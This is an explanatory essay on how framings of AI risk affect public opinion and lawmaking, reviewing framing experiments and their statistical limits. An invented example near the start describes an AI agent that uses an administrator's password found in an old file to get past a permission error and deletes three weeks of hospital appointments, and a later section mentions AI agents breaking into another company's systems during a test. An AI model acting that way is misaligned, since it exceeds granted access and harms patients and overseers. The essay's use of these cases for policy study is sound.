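# How the framing of AI risk shapes the policy that results

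## What a policy frame is and how its effects are measured

In political science and communication research, a frame is a description of a problem that selects some aspects of it and so suggests a cause, a judgement and a remedy. People describe the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) as a threat to jobs, a danger to children, a possible cause of human extinction, or a contest with China that the United States might lose. A legislator who sees AI mainly as an employment problem will probably think about retraining and unemployment insurance, while one who sees it as a military technology will think about export controls. Researchers who study framing try to find out how much of the resulting policy is due to the frame and how much lawmakers would have adopted anyway.

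Most studies of framing start from Entman's *Framing* (1993), which defines framing as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more noticeable, meaningful or memorable in a text. A frame can define a problem, diagnose its cause, pass a moral judgement and suggest a remedy. A single sentence may do several of these things, and a text need not do all four. Entman's example is the cold war frame in American news. Journalists who used it treated certain foreign civil wars as problems, named communist rebels as the cause, condemned atheistic aggression and recommended American support for the other side.

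An invented incident shows how this works for AI. A hospital uses an AI agent, a program that carries out computer tasks by itself, to tidy up its appointment system. The agent runs into a permission error, finds an administrator's password in an old file, logs in with it and deletes three weeks of appointments. Two commentators agree on all these facts and describe the incident as follows.

| Function | As a faulty product | As a loss of control |
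|---|---|---|
| Problem | Patients missed treatment because of bad software | An AI system got round a limit that people had set |
| Cause | The vendor never tested the agent in a hospital | Developers cannot yet make capable systems keep to limits |
| Judgement | The vendor was careless with its customers | Companies are reckless to build stronger systems first |
| Remedy | Liability for vendors, and tests before sale | A licence for training the most capable systems |

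Both descriptions could be true, though the commentator on the left says little about the password and the one on the right says little about the patients. Entman thought such omissions could matter as much as what a text includes. He observed that before the 1991 Gulf War, American elites tacitly agreed not to argue for negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, so the news offered two remedies: war now, or sanctions now with war probably later. Critics who wanted something else were not newsworthy by the usual standards, gained few adherents and put no pressure on anyone. The link from problem to remedy is looser than the table suggests, though, because someone could accept the whole diagnosis on the right and still want only a duty to report such incidents.

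### Equivalence and emphasis

*The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence* (Druckman, 2001) distinguishes two different things that researchers have called "framing". Equivalence framing means stating the same facts in logically equivalent words, such as 5% unemployment or 95% employment. Emphasis framing means stressing different considerations about the same issue. For example, a speaker can present a Ku Klux Klan rally as a matter of free speech or of public safety.

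The famous equivalence experiment is the disease problem in Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. Under Program A, "200 people will be saved". Program B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of 152 respondents, 72% chose the certain option, A. A separate group of 155 read the same story with the outcomes stated as deaths. Under Program C, "400 people will die". Program D had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. In this group, 22% chose the certain option, C.

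Programmes C and D are A and B reworded. The expected number of survivors is 200 in all four, since a third of 600 is 200. Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal with prospect theory, in which people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further unit counts for less than the one before. If *v* is the value that a person attaches to an outcome, then *v*(200) is more than a third of *v*(600), so the certain rescue looks better than the gamble. Likewise, 400 deaths feel more than two-thirds as bad as 600, so people gamble to avoid a certain loss. In the theory, people also give moderate probabilities too little weight, which strengthens both preferences.

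This kind of wording effect can occur in AI debates. A company can advertise that its filter blocks 95% of dangerous requests, and a critic can reply that it lets 5% through. But most frames in these debates differ in what they emphasize. Someone who warns of extinction and someone who warns of layoffs are making different claims, and a citizen can consistently want strict licensing after hearing the first and wage insurance after hearing the second. Druckman concluded that, apart from some isolated cases, citizens use frames in a competent and well-reasoned way. Since most AI frames don't just reword the same fact, the 50-point swing in the disease problem shouldn't be assumed to carry over to AI policy. Emphasis frames also often add new information, which makes it hard to tell whether the emphasis or the information changed a reader's mind.

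### The main frames of AI risk

Eight descriptions account for most of what politicians and campaigners say about the subject.

- **Existential risk:** AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.
- **Race with China:** The United States and China are competing to lead in AI, and one side must win.
- **National security:** Hostile states or groups could use or steal AI to attack the country.
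- **Children:** Chatbots and other AI products can harm young people who are poorly placed to protect themselves.
- **Jobs:** AI will take away people's work and income, or give employers too much power over them.
- **Bias and rights:** Automated decisions can discriminate against people and violate their rights.
- **Consumer protection:** Companies sell AI products that deceive or injure the people who use them.
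- **Regulation as a brake on innovation:** Rules on AI will slow a valuable industry, so lawmakers should be wary of writing them.

In practice the frames appear together. Carrier Management (2026) reported on a meeting at which Representative Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, combined two frames when he asked a panel whether the country, in "this AI race", might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who now works for the AI Policy Network, answered in terms of national security and warned that the country could lose its competitive edge. Robert Atkinson, founder of a technology think tank, said he did not think AI was going to kill us.

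The mix of frames also shifts with time and place. By the middle of 2025, the race with China had become the dominant concern in Congress, according to R Street's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025), though this is one think-tank witness's impression after three hearings. The innovation frame was also prominent that year. Mondaq (2025) quoted the subcommittee chair Scott Fitzgerald in favour of a "light-touch regulatory approach". Outside Congress, *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) sorted news stories and Twitter posts into topics by which words appear together, and found bias as a topic in both. The Twitter posts also had a topic on existential risk, with phrases such as "take over" and "wipe out", while the news stories had one on campaigns against such risks.

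*Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) measured the jobs frame across countries by classifying what members of 33 parliaments said about AI and work. Lost jobs and insecure incomes made up 53.1% of the talk about threats, and control over workers made up 19.5%. The talk about responses was more evenly divided. Safeguards against displacement took up 27.2% of it and regulation compatible with innovation 23.7%, while rules on algorithmic management, platform work and human oversight came last at 13.0%. Parliamentarians largely agreed on the threat but not on the response, which is some evidence that the first of Entman's functions, defining the problem, does not determine the fourth, recommending a remedy.

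### Five outcomes

Claims that a frame "works" are often unclear about what it works at. There are at least five candidates.

*Public support* is the share of people who tell pollsters they favour a policy, and it depends on how the pollsters ask. Entman imagined an issue on which three frames produce 40%, 50% and 60% approval, and pointed out that there is no obvious way to decide which figure is the public's real opinion. *A place on the agenda* means that officials spend time on the problem by holding hearings, introducing bills or commissioning reports. *Adoption* means that a legislature passes the law or an executive issues the order. *Content* is what the text requires, from whom, and who enforces it. *Durability* is whether the measure survives repeal, court challenges, neglect by the enforcing agency and, for a state law in the United States, preemption, in which a federal rule overrides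 it.

A frame can help with one of these and harm another. Sponsors sometimes get a bill through by removing the duties that made it worth passing, and a frame that attracted attention may also have attracted the opponents who later strip the law of its substance. Even a call for legislation is weak evidence of what the law would contain. In January 2026 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told a House subcommittee that Congress should write a national AI framework. *AI Framework Should Be Priority for Congress, Trump Adviser Says* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) gives his reasons as American dominance of the industry and "regulatory clarity and certainty", which a strict framework or a nearly empty one could serve.

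Content is also the hardest of the five to quantify. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) tries to do so by giving laws and orders separate scores for antitrust, industrial policy, national security, civil and human rights, and safety and security. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the developers of the most capable models, scores 55.28 for safety and security and 49.34 for industrial policy. Executive Order 14365, on a national policy framework for AI, scores 49.26 for safety and security and 52.27 for industrial policy. The ordering is plausible, but the gaps are only a few points, and a score for a whole document cannot show whether a particular duty can be effectively enforced.

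### From a description to a legal text

A frame has to pass through several steps to end up in a statute, and any of them can fail. Someone, such as a campaigner, company, scientist or official, has to put the description into circulation, and other people have to take it up. Druckman separates frames in communication, the words and images a speaker uses, from frames in thought, what a listener regards as relevant. Entman warns that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced any reader. If enough voters or colleagues adopt the frame, a committee may hold a hearing, and whoever chooses the witnesses decides which descriptions the members hear. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) studies this stage in six Senate Judiciary hearings from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. It first classifies who testified and who did not, then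 examines the stories the witnesses told.

The sponsor's staff then turn the description into a bill that sets out findings, definitions, who must comply, what they must do and who enforces it. Other members amend the text in exchange for their votes, an executive signs or vetoes it, and regulators and judges then interpret it. This can all happen without the public, since a lobbyist may give a definition directly to a committee's staff.

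Sometimes a policymaker's description of a problem can be compared directly with a draft law. At a House hearing in June 2025, a sponsor of the Chip Security Act called AI "the defining strategic asset of the 21st century" and warned that the Chinese Communist Party would seize it if Congress failed to act (U.S. Congress, 2025). The bill would require location checks on advanced chips and oblige American companies to alert the government when they detect diversion. The remedy fits the problem and the culprit that the sponsor described, but the transcript does not show which of the three the sponsor thought of first.

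### Reading a framing experiment

Experiments can test one link in this sequence, the effect of a speaker's words on a reader's opinion. Researchers randomly assign people to read different descriptions, then ask everyone the same question. Because the assignment is random, the groups should otherwise be alike on average, so any difference in their answers beyond what chance would produce is the effect of the description.

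Suppose 1,000 people read about AI as a danger to children and 1,000 read a neutral text, and 60% of the first group and 55% of the second support a new law. The estimated effect is 5 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary from sample to sample, is the square root of (0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 1,000) + (0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 1,000), or about 2.2 points. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval of about 0.7 to 9.3 points. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the children frame raised support, but poor evidence of how much. With 250 people in each group, the same percentages would give an interval from −3.7 to 13.7 points, which includes no effect. For the disease problem, the interval is roughly 40 to 60 points. The effect was so large that the interval is far from zero even with groups of about 150.

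The meaning of a five-point gain in support for a law depends on whether the comparison group read a neutral text or a rival frame. The gain is also a net figure, so some readers may have moved away from the law while more moved towards it. A researcher who tests ten frames and reports the one with the largest effect will usually overstate that effect, because chance probably contributed to it.

Amsalem and Zoizner (2020), in *Real, but Limited*, pooled 138 experiments on political framing. On average, frames had medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions but negligible effects on behaviour. Effects were small in the more realistic studies where people met competing frames. By the usual convention, a medium effect is about half a standard deviation and a small one about a fifth. If opinions follow a bell curve, a medium effect would raise support from 50% to about 69%, and a small one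 would raise it to about 58%. The 5-point change in the worked example is about 0.13 standard deviations, which is less than a small effect. The finding on behaviour should worry campaigners most, since a legislator is more likely to notice calls and votes than a change in survey respondents' attitudes.

Results on unfamiliar topics also don't necessarily carry over to heated ones. *Reality Bites* (Bechtel and colleagues, 2015) reports a survey experiment run during a bitter Swiss referendum on immigration, in which voters responded to frames by falling back on their existing party loyalties, whichever side the frame favored.

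### Why a matching law is weak evidence

No one can randomly assign frames to parliaments, so claims about adoption, content and durability rest mostly on case histories. Even when a frame becomes common and a matching law follows, the frame may not have produced the law. A dramatic event may have caused both the talk and the law. The sponsor may have wanted the measure for years and chosen the description most likely to win support at the time. Or an industry may have got the text it lobbied for, and would have got it under any description.

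The same problem affects complaints about frames. Critics often say that talk of existential risk distracts from the harm AI does today, because it feeds hype and investment and lets technology executives dominate the policy debate. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines each premise of this argument, considering whether the supposed effect exists and then whether the talk caused it. It notes that companies in profit-making markets commonly seek influence and prefer to regulate themselves, including in markets where nobody mentions extinction. The talk may still have had an effect, but to show that it did, critics need to compare what happened with what would have happened without it.

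Case histories can supply part of that comparison. If a clause was in a draft before the frame became popular, the frame is not why it was included. If two legislatures heard the same description and passed different laws, something other than the description explains why the laws differ. Early drafts of the Chip Security Act and its sponsors' correspondence might show whether the sponsors wanted location checks before they settled on how to describe the threat.

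## How frames change public support for AI regulation

Most randomized experiments on how descriptions of AI affect public opinion compare good news about AI with bad news. Few compare one danger with another, although those comparisons would be more useful to a campaigner deciding whether to emphasize job losses or extinction. A short text can generally change people's beliefs about AI quite a lot, but it changes their support for regulation much less.

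### Good news against bad news

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) tested the mildest treatment, using frames of one sentence each. In March 2020, the researchers surveyed 1,936 American adults from a nationally representative panel. Everyone read a one-sentence definition of AI. One group also read a "social progress" frame, which said that AI can make people safer, improve lives and solve many of the world's problems. Another read a "Pandora's box" frame, which said that AI brings many dangers, will disrupt lives and could end humanity. A third group read both frames, and a control group read only the definition. The researchers then asked about developing AI, publicly funding research on it and banning it, and averaged the answers into an index of support for AI from 0 to 4.

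Support averaged 2.59 after the progress frame, 2.41 after the Pandora's box frame and 2.50 in the control group. The difference between the two frames was 0.17 standard deviations, slightly less than what researchers usually call a small effect, and neither frame's average differed detectably from the control group's. Among people who read both framing sentences, as they might in a real debate, support averaged 2.55.

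Some participants also saw pictures, which made no clear difference by themselves. But support for AI ranged from 2.70 among people who saw the progress frame with Amazon's and Apple's voice assistants to 2.22 among those who saw the Pandora's box frame with the killer machines of the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films. Chance probably widened this gap, because it compares the highest and lowest of 16 combinations. The index also measures whether people like AI, not whether they want rules for it, and someone who is enthusiastic about AI can still want the government to inspect it.

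A later experiment, conducted in May 2024 with 3,165 Americans, used longer texts and asked about regulation directly. Some participants read a mock news article of a little over 400 words, which described either how AI would improve health care, work, public safety and education or the harm it could do in those areas. A control group read only a definition. On a seven-point scale, the article on risks raised the importance people attached to federal regulation of AI by 0.21 points, while the article on benefits did not detectably lower it. Readers of the risk article also agreed more strongly, by 0.31 points, that scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before releasing more AI applications.

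The experiment's design leaves some doubt about these figures. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article, so this filter didn't apply to them. The remaining readers may have been more patient than the control group, and patient people may answer questions about regulation differently. Each article also covered several subjects, so the experiment can't separate the effects of jobs, surveillance and schooling.

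*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports a 2025 experiment that divided 2,142 Americans into five groups. Four groups read a short text about either the energy AI can save or the energy it uses, attributed to either a scientist or a journalist. The fifth, the control group, read nothing. Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies, on a scale from −100 to 100, averaged 41.7 in the control group. The texts about energy use raised support by 5.4 points, and the texts about energy savings lowered it by 4.2. Attributing the text to a scientist rather than a journalist made almost no difference.

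The evidence for those two changes is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The researchers had predicted the direction of each effect, so they used one-sided tests, which check for a change only in that direction. If the negative texts had no effect, a rise this large would occur by chance 2.7% of the time. The more common two-sided test gives 5.4%, just over the usual limit of 5%. For the positive texts, even the one-sided figure was above that limit, at 6.9%, yet the abstract lists lower support for regulation among the effects of positive messages.

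### Beliefs move more than policy views

Participants in both the 2024 and 2025 experiments said what effects they expected AI to have and what they thought the government should do about it. The scales differ, but dividing each change by the length of its scale makes the results roughly comparable.

| What people read | Change in beliefs about AI's effects | Change in support for regulation |
|---|---|---|
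| Article on AI's risks (2024) | 13% of the scale, more negative | 3.5% of the scale, upwards |
| Article on AI's benefits (2024) | 7%, more positive | No detectable change |
| Texts on the energy AI uses (Brodeur and colleagues) | 15%, more negative | 2.7%, upwards |
| Texts on the energy AI saves (Brodeur and colleagues) | 10%, more positive | 2.1%, downwards, possibly chance |

The bad news changed beliefs by similar amounts in both experiments. It changed support for regulation about a quarter as much as it changed beliefs in one experiment, and less than a fifth as much in the other. This may be partly because support was already fairly high, leaving fewer people to persuade. Views on regulation also depend on things that a text about AI's effects doesn't address, such as whether the reader trusts the government to regulate well.

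How closely the text matches the policy also seems to matter. Brodeur and colleagues also asked about subsidies for heating and cooling systems that use AI. The positive texts raised support for these subsidies by 15.4 points, or almost 8% of the scale, probably because they described AI that saves energy in buildings, which is what the subsidies would pay for. The negative texts were about AI in general and lowered support by only 6.3 points, an effect that was not statistically significant without control variables. Campaigners for a particular law would therefore probably win more support by describing the problem it would solve than by describing the dangers of AI in general.

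Surveys without an experiment also link worry with support. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covers seven countries, people who perceived AI as a high risk agreed more strongly that it requires regulation. But this doesn't show that worry causes support. A cautious temperament could produce both, and then a campaign that raised worry would not necessarily raise support. The experiments are better evidence of cause, and they suggest that when worry rises, support for regulation also rises, but by much less.

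### Frames about bias and about victims

The largest testing programme has been for the bias frame, although its published results contain little about policy. The FrameWorks Institute, an American nonprofit that advises advocates on how to talk about social issues, describes three online surveys in *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026). The surveys included 7,867 American adults in total and ran between July 2022 and March 2023. In each survey, some people read a short message about AI and bias, which stayed on the screen for at least 30 seconds, while a control group went directly to the questions.

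The messages that worked best explained how a biased society produces biased data and so biased results. In one that compared AI to an echo, agreement that biased generative AI causes harm was 1.75% above the control group when AI was said to echo the bias of society, which may be chance, and 6.5% above when it was said to echo the interests of powerful people. Saying that AI "amplifies" bias lowered agreement that AI is unbiased by about 4%.

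These are effects on how well people understand bias. The surveys also asked whether people supported particular policies, such as letting citizens sue companies whose AI products cause harm or making companies check their products for bias every year. The results FrameWorks publishes in support of its recommendations do not include those answers. The frames may have had little or no effect on support for these policies.

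The number of messages tested is another reason for caution. The three surveys compared 32 messages with control groups on at least five sets of questions each, for at least 160 comparisons. If no message had any effect, about eight of those comparisons would still pass the usual 5% test by chance. FrameWorks also used focus groups and interviews to choose its recommendations, which gives some protection against flukes, but the few effects it has published are probably overestimates. Most of the fieldwork also took place around the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

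Advocates often tell stories about single victims, and there is some evidence that these stories raise concern about AI. In an experiment described in *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia rated their concern about AI before and after reading a story of harm. Every story increased concern, and stories about an identifiable person increased it more than stories told in statistics. Asking the same question twice can push answers upwards, since people guess what the researcher hopes to see, but that would apply to both kinds of story and so wouldn't explain the gap between them. The experiment measured concern, not support for regulation, and in the experiments above only a fraction of a change in belief carried over to that support.

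### Fear and hope about extinction

Apart from work on the race with China, few experiments isolate one of the main frames of AI risk and measure support for a law. Roniger ran the most direct test of the existential-risk frame for a master's dissertation at Oxford in 2023 or soon after. She randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. Three groups each read a version of an article on how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, through people who misuse it or systems that escape control. The fearful version dealt only with the risks, the hopeful version stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed version went from fear to hope. The control group read no article.

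The fearful article raised people's estimates of the risk the most. On a seven-point scale, 9% of its readers rated the existential risk from AI "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. The share who rated it "extremely low" was a third of the control group's.

The order was different for regulation. Roniger asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Readers of all three articles supported this more than the control group did. Support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, though the differences among the three were small enough to be chance. The fearful article increased support the most for a six-month pause in some AI development.

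People may want an agency if they believe it would work, and a pause if they are frightened. In Roniger's data, support for an agency was higher among readers who felt more fear and among those who thought regulation would be effective. Readers of the hopeful article rated regulation as more effective than readers of the fearful one did, and they also found their article more credible. But Roniger controlled only which article people read, not how they felt about it. Readers who already favoured regulation may have been more willing to say that it works, so this explanation is less certain than the finding that the articles raised support.

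There was also only one article for each tone, and Roniger wrote all three. She acknowledges that the articles probably differed in more than tone, and that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses. The comparison with the control group is still informative, because all three articles were about catastrophe. People who read an article with the existential-risk frame, in any of these tones, were more in favour of a regulator than people who read nothing.

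Fear of AI may not increase support for regulation equally among all voters. Roniger notes that Republicans already perceive more risk from AI than others do but are less supportive of regulating it. If so, a campaign that tries to frighten Republicans into supporting a new agency is trying to convince them of a risk they already see. Across seven countries, however, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* found no relationship between political ideology and support for AI regulation, so the pattern may be specific to the United States or to the idea of a federal agency.

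### A ranking of eighteen messages

The best-known evidence against the existential-risk frame is *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 about 18 short messages on AI. There were three messages for each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. The aim was to find the messages most likely to make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

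The survey used best-worst scaling, also called maximum difference scaling, to compare 18 messages. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages chosen at random, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. Respondents saw each message an average of 3.3 times, and each message appeared about 3,540 times across the whole sample.

The simplest way to score a message is to subtract the number of times people picked it as worst from the number of times they picked it as best, then divide by the number of times it appeared. For example, if a message appeared 3,540 times and people picked it as best 1,200 times and as worst 700 times, its score would be (1,200 − 700) ÷ 3,540, or about 0.14. Scores range from −1, if people picked the message as worst every time it appeared, to 1, if they picked it as best every time. Analysts often fit a statistical model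 to the choices instead, which usually produces a similar ranking.

Best-worst questions solve two problems with ordinary ratings by making people choose between messages. When people rate 18 worthy messages from 1 to 7, many give nearly all of them a 5 or a 6, and some rate everything higher than other people do.

Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by messages about children. The three messages about children also had the most consistent scores, which suggests that the theme works in various wordings. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk came last overall. Existential risk was last or second to last in most groups but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, so the paper's abstract slightly overstates the result when it calls this the lowest-performing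 theme "across all demographics".

A weapon of mass destruction and a machine that escapes control could both kill a great many people, so the gap between the two catastrophic themes suggests that the size of a disaster is not what puts people off. They may find it easier to picture a terrorist with a weapon than a machine escaping control.

#### What the ranking leaves out

Best-worst scores are relative. Every question produces one best pick and one worst pick, so the picks cancel out across the 18 messages, and some messages must score below zero even if all 18 would make people more likely to act. The test also had no untreated group, so nobody knows how willing respondents were to act before they saw any message. It didn't measure support for a law either.

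In an invented example, 50% of people support a licensing law when they have read nothing. Support is 58% after a message about jobs, 57% after one about children and 54% after one about extinction. If people also prefer the messages in that order, extinction ranks last in a best-worst test. If the extinction message instead lowered support to 46%, it would still rank last, with the same score. A campaigner could not tell from that score whether the message raises support for the law slightly or lowers it.

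Three messages are also a small sample of what people might say about a theme. One message on mental health, in which a chatbot therapist made its user doubt what was real, did so badly that it lowered the theme's average, which would otherwise have been zero. Better messages about existential risk might likewise have raised that theme's average, though Trippenbach and colleagues found that theme generally mattered more than style.

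The messages people call compelling in a survey may not be the ones that make them act. In the focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics. Many thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. This is a reason to doubt that the winning theme would move people to act, especially since frames usually have weak effects on behaviour.

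The authors work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, which run campaigns. They favour a strategy built on everyday harms, and the test supports it, which is a reason to want an independent replication. But they have no obvious motive to play down the risk of extinction. They write that warnings of mortal danger drew them to the subject, and they hope that campaigns about everyday harms will lead to rules that also reduce catastrophic risk.

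### Why the two results can both be right

Roniger found that articles about catastrophe raised support for a regulator, while Trippenbach and colleagues found that messages about existential risk were the least compelling of six kinds. These results are compatible because Roniger compared the frame with no message, and Trippenbach and colleagues compared it with other frames. The extinction message in the invented example above would raise support from 50% to 54% in a study like Roniger's, but would still rank last in a study like Trippenbach and colleagues'.

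The materials also differed. Roniger's participants read a whole article, which had room to explain how a catastrophe could happen and, in two versions, what people could do about it. A one-line message has no room for either, and extinction probably needs more explanation than unemployment does. The outcomes differed too. People can support an agency in a survey without having to do anything, but they may think harder before saying that a message would get them to contact a politician.

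People may still be concerned about a risk they rank low. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, around 60% of people in various polls say they are concerned about losing control of AI. In their organisation's June 2025 survey of five countries, 57% were concerned about jobs and 60% about AI's effect on relationships. The themes are nearly tied when people can express concern about all of them, and the large differences appear when people have to choose.

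Trippenbach and colleagues' explanations are less well supported than the ranking. They propose that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and have trouble engaging with dangers they can't relate to their own lives, but acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms operate for AI. Roniger's results fit poorly with the simple form of the idea that people shut out messages about death, since her most frightening article raised people's estimates of the risk the most. The article's lower credibility might be a milder form of the same resistance.

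A campaign that has room for only one sentence and can choose its subject should rely more on the ranking, which favours jobs or children. An organisation that will talk about extinction anyway should give more weight to Roniger's study, which suggests that talking about extinction can help and that the message should mention a remedy. Neither study shows how much support for the same law would differ between a jobs message and an extinction message, so the difference could be trivial.

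### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Both campaigners and people in the industry have complained that speculation about future AI risks distracts from more immediate problems. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, argued in October 2023 that putting hypothetical existential harms above existing ones shifts resources and legislators' attention. A month later Nick Clegg, then head of global affairs at Meta, warned against letting speculative predictions crowd out nearer problems.

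Talk of existential risk from AI could distract the public, institutions, or both from AI's immediate harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this on the public, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards. Participants saw news headlines that depicted AI as a catastrophic risk, focused on its immediate effects on society, or emphasized its benefits. The researchers then compared how concerned people were about various risks.

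People who saw headlines about AI catastrophe did not worry less about bias, disinformation or lost jobs, which is evidence against the claim that such warnings distract from present harms. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, a summary of the research, reports that the headlines increased fears of a catastrophe, but that people remained much more concerned about present problems.

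This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that people who hear about extinction stop caring about discrimination. It doesn't show the effect of years of repeated coverage, since participants saw the headlines only within a survey. Worry is also a poor measure of the resources Buolamwini had in mind. People can worry about both problems at once, but hearing time or grant money spent on one is no longer available for the other.

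The evidence on institutions is only observational and comes mostly from 2023, when extinction suddenly became a mainstream topic. President Biden's executive order on AI that October dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as more catastrophic dangers. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, compared with $0.57 million over five years in 2021. The AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November better supports critics who say that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. Three of its four round tables on risks covered subjects related to existential risk, while democracy, civil rights and fairness shared the fourth. The organisers replied that international bodies and national governments were already dealing with those harms elsewhere.

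Google searches give a similarly mixed picture. An analyst who works on AI governance used search data from January 2022 onwards to estimate whether interest in existential risk changed interest in 14 related topics, people and organisations, after controlling for interest in AI as a whole. For ten of them, the effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero. More interest in existential risk was associated with less interest in copyright and slightly less in "AI ethics", but with more interest in the Algorithmic Justice League and in Emily Bender, a linguist who is critical of the existential-risk frame. The estimates are reliable only if nothing else influenced both sets of searches, which is unlikely in a year with so much AI news, so even these four results are weak evidence.

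The grants and the executive order suggest that the institutions behind them were still interested in present harms. The existential-risk frame may still have taken time or money from other causes in particular places.

Some evidence suggests that a frame designed to raise concern about AI's present harms may also lower concern about future ones. The FrameWorks Institute recommends defining AI as a computer process that finds patterns in data and has no awareness. It reports that people in its focus groups and interviews who had expected AI to take over seemed reassured by this definition, and it counts that as an advantage because they could then concentrate on bias. This evidence comes from conversations with small groups, so it is much weaker than Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. But it concerns a deliberate attempt to push one danger into the background, and the catastrophic headlines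 in their experiments were not such an attempt.

### No known experiment since July 2026

All of these experiments predate the July 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into an outside company's systems during a test. As of early October 2026, there seem to be no published framing experiments conducted since then. The ranking from October 2025 may therefore be out of date, particularly for messages about loss of control.

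The incidents could also help show why existential risk ranked so low. If people struggled with the subject because it was abstract and had no precedent, a message that starts from a real break-in should do better than the 2025 messages did, but a precedent shouldn't help much if people avoid thinking about their own deaths.

In a good experiment, researchers would randomly assign people to read about jobs, children, loss of control or nothing, and then ask all of them about the same law. They would need about 4,400 people in each group, or more than 17,000 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of three percentage points between two messages when support is around 50%. That is well over the combined total of Hoes and Gilardi's three experiments. With smaller samples, researchers will often be unable to tell which of two good messages is better.

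## How frames win lawmakers' attention

Lawmakers have time for only a few of the problems brought to them. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain how they choose, and why Washington can ignore a subject for years and then suddenly treat it as urgent. Frames have a specific role in his account, and experiments on legislators and the events of September 2026 offer some evidence of how effective they are in that role.

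### Kingdon's three streams

Kingdon thought that problems, proposals and politics develop largely independently. Officials learn about problems from statistics, accidents and complaints. Specialists in agencies, universities and congressional offices work on proposals, often for years and often before anyone has a problem for them to solve. Politics changes as elections bring in new people and the national mood shifts. A proposal has a good chance only when it is ready, officials see a problem it might solve and the politics is favourable. Kingdon called this opportunity a policy window. A crisis or a change of government can open one, and it usually closes soon afterwards.

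While the window is open, a proposal's supporters have to persuade others that it solves the problem, and they use a frame to do so. Suppose a legislator has had a licensing bill ready for two years when an AI agent deletes a hospital's appointments, as in the earlier example. The bill looks like the answer if colleagues see the incident as a loss of control, but another legislator's liability bill looks better if they see it as the result of a faulty product.

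Kingdon also distinguished the list of subjects that officials are paying serious attention to from the much shorter list of subjects they are about to decide on. A frame can get a problem onto the first list without getting it onto the second. Policy windows are easier to recognize after a law has passed than before, so Kingdon's account is more useful for describing past cases than for predicting new ones.

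### Emails to state legislators

Schiff and Schiff (2023) ran the most direct test of how AI frames affect lawmakers, reported in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*. In late 2021 they worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices, inviting them to a webinar on AI. They randomly assigned each office one of six emails, which combined three types of content with two frames. The content was a story, expert information with a fact sheet, or, for the control group, only background on the think tank. The frame was either economic and geopolitical or ethical and social. The story with the first frame was about growing competition between the United States and China, and the story with the second was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition.

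Schiff and Schiff measured engagement by clicks on links to further material, registrations for the webinar and attendance. Compared with the control emails, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%. The ethical frame did as well as the economic one, and in their summary of the research they say this was true regardless of political party. An advocate in 2021 apparently didn't have to present AI as an economic matter to get a legislator's office to look at it, although the study could have missed a small advantage for either frame.

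The 28% and 34% are relative increases, and the absolute numbers in this kind of mailing are usually small. For *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data*, Purtle, Nelson and colleagues (2022) emailed 6,509 state legislators about child maltreatment. About 18.7% opened the email, 3.2% clicked on the link to a policy brief, and 0.3%, or 16 people, asked to consult the researcher. If Schiff and Schiff's control group had engaged at that 3.2% rate, a 34% increase would mean about one more office per hundred.

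Purtle and colleagues also found that a frame may get more legislators to open an email without getting more of them to read further. Legislators opened 22.8% of emails that had figures for their own state and a subject line mentioning economic impact, against 18.5% of emails with only national figures and no economic evidence. The click rates on the brief were 3.3% and 2.9%, a difference that chance could easily produce. The gain in openings came entirely from Democrats. That gain is doubtful because the researchers had assigned whole states to each version, and it was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for similarities among legislators from the same state.

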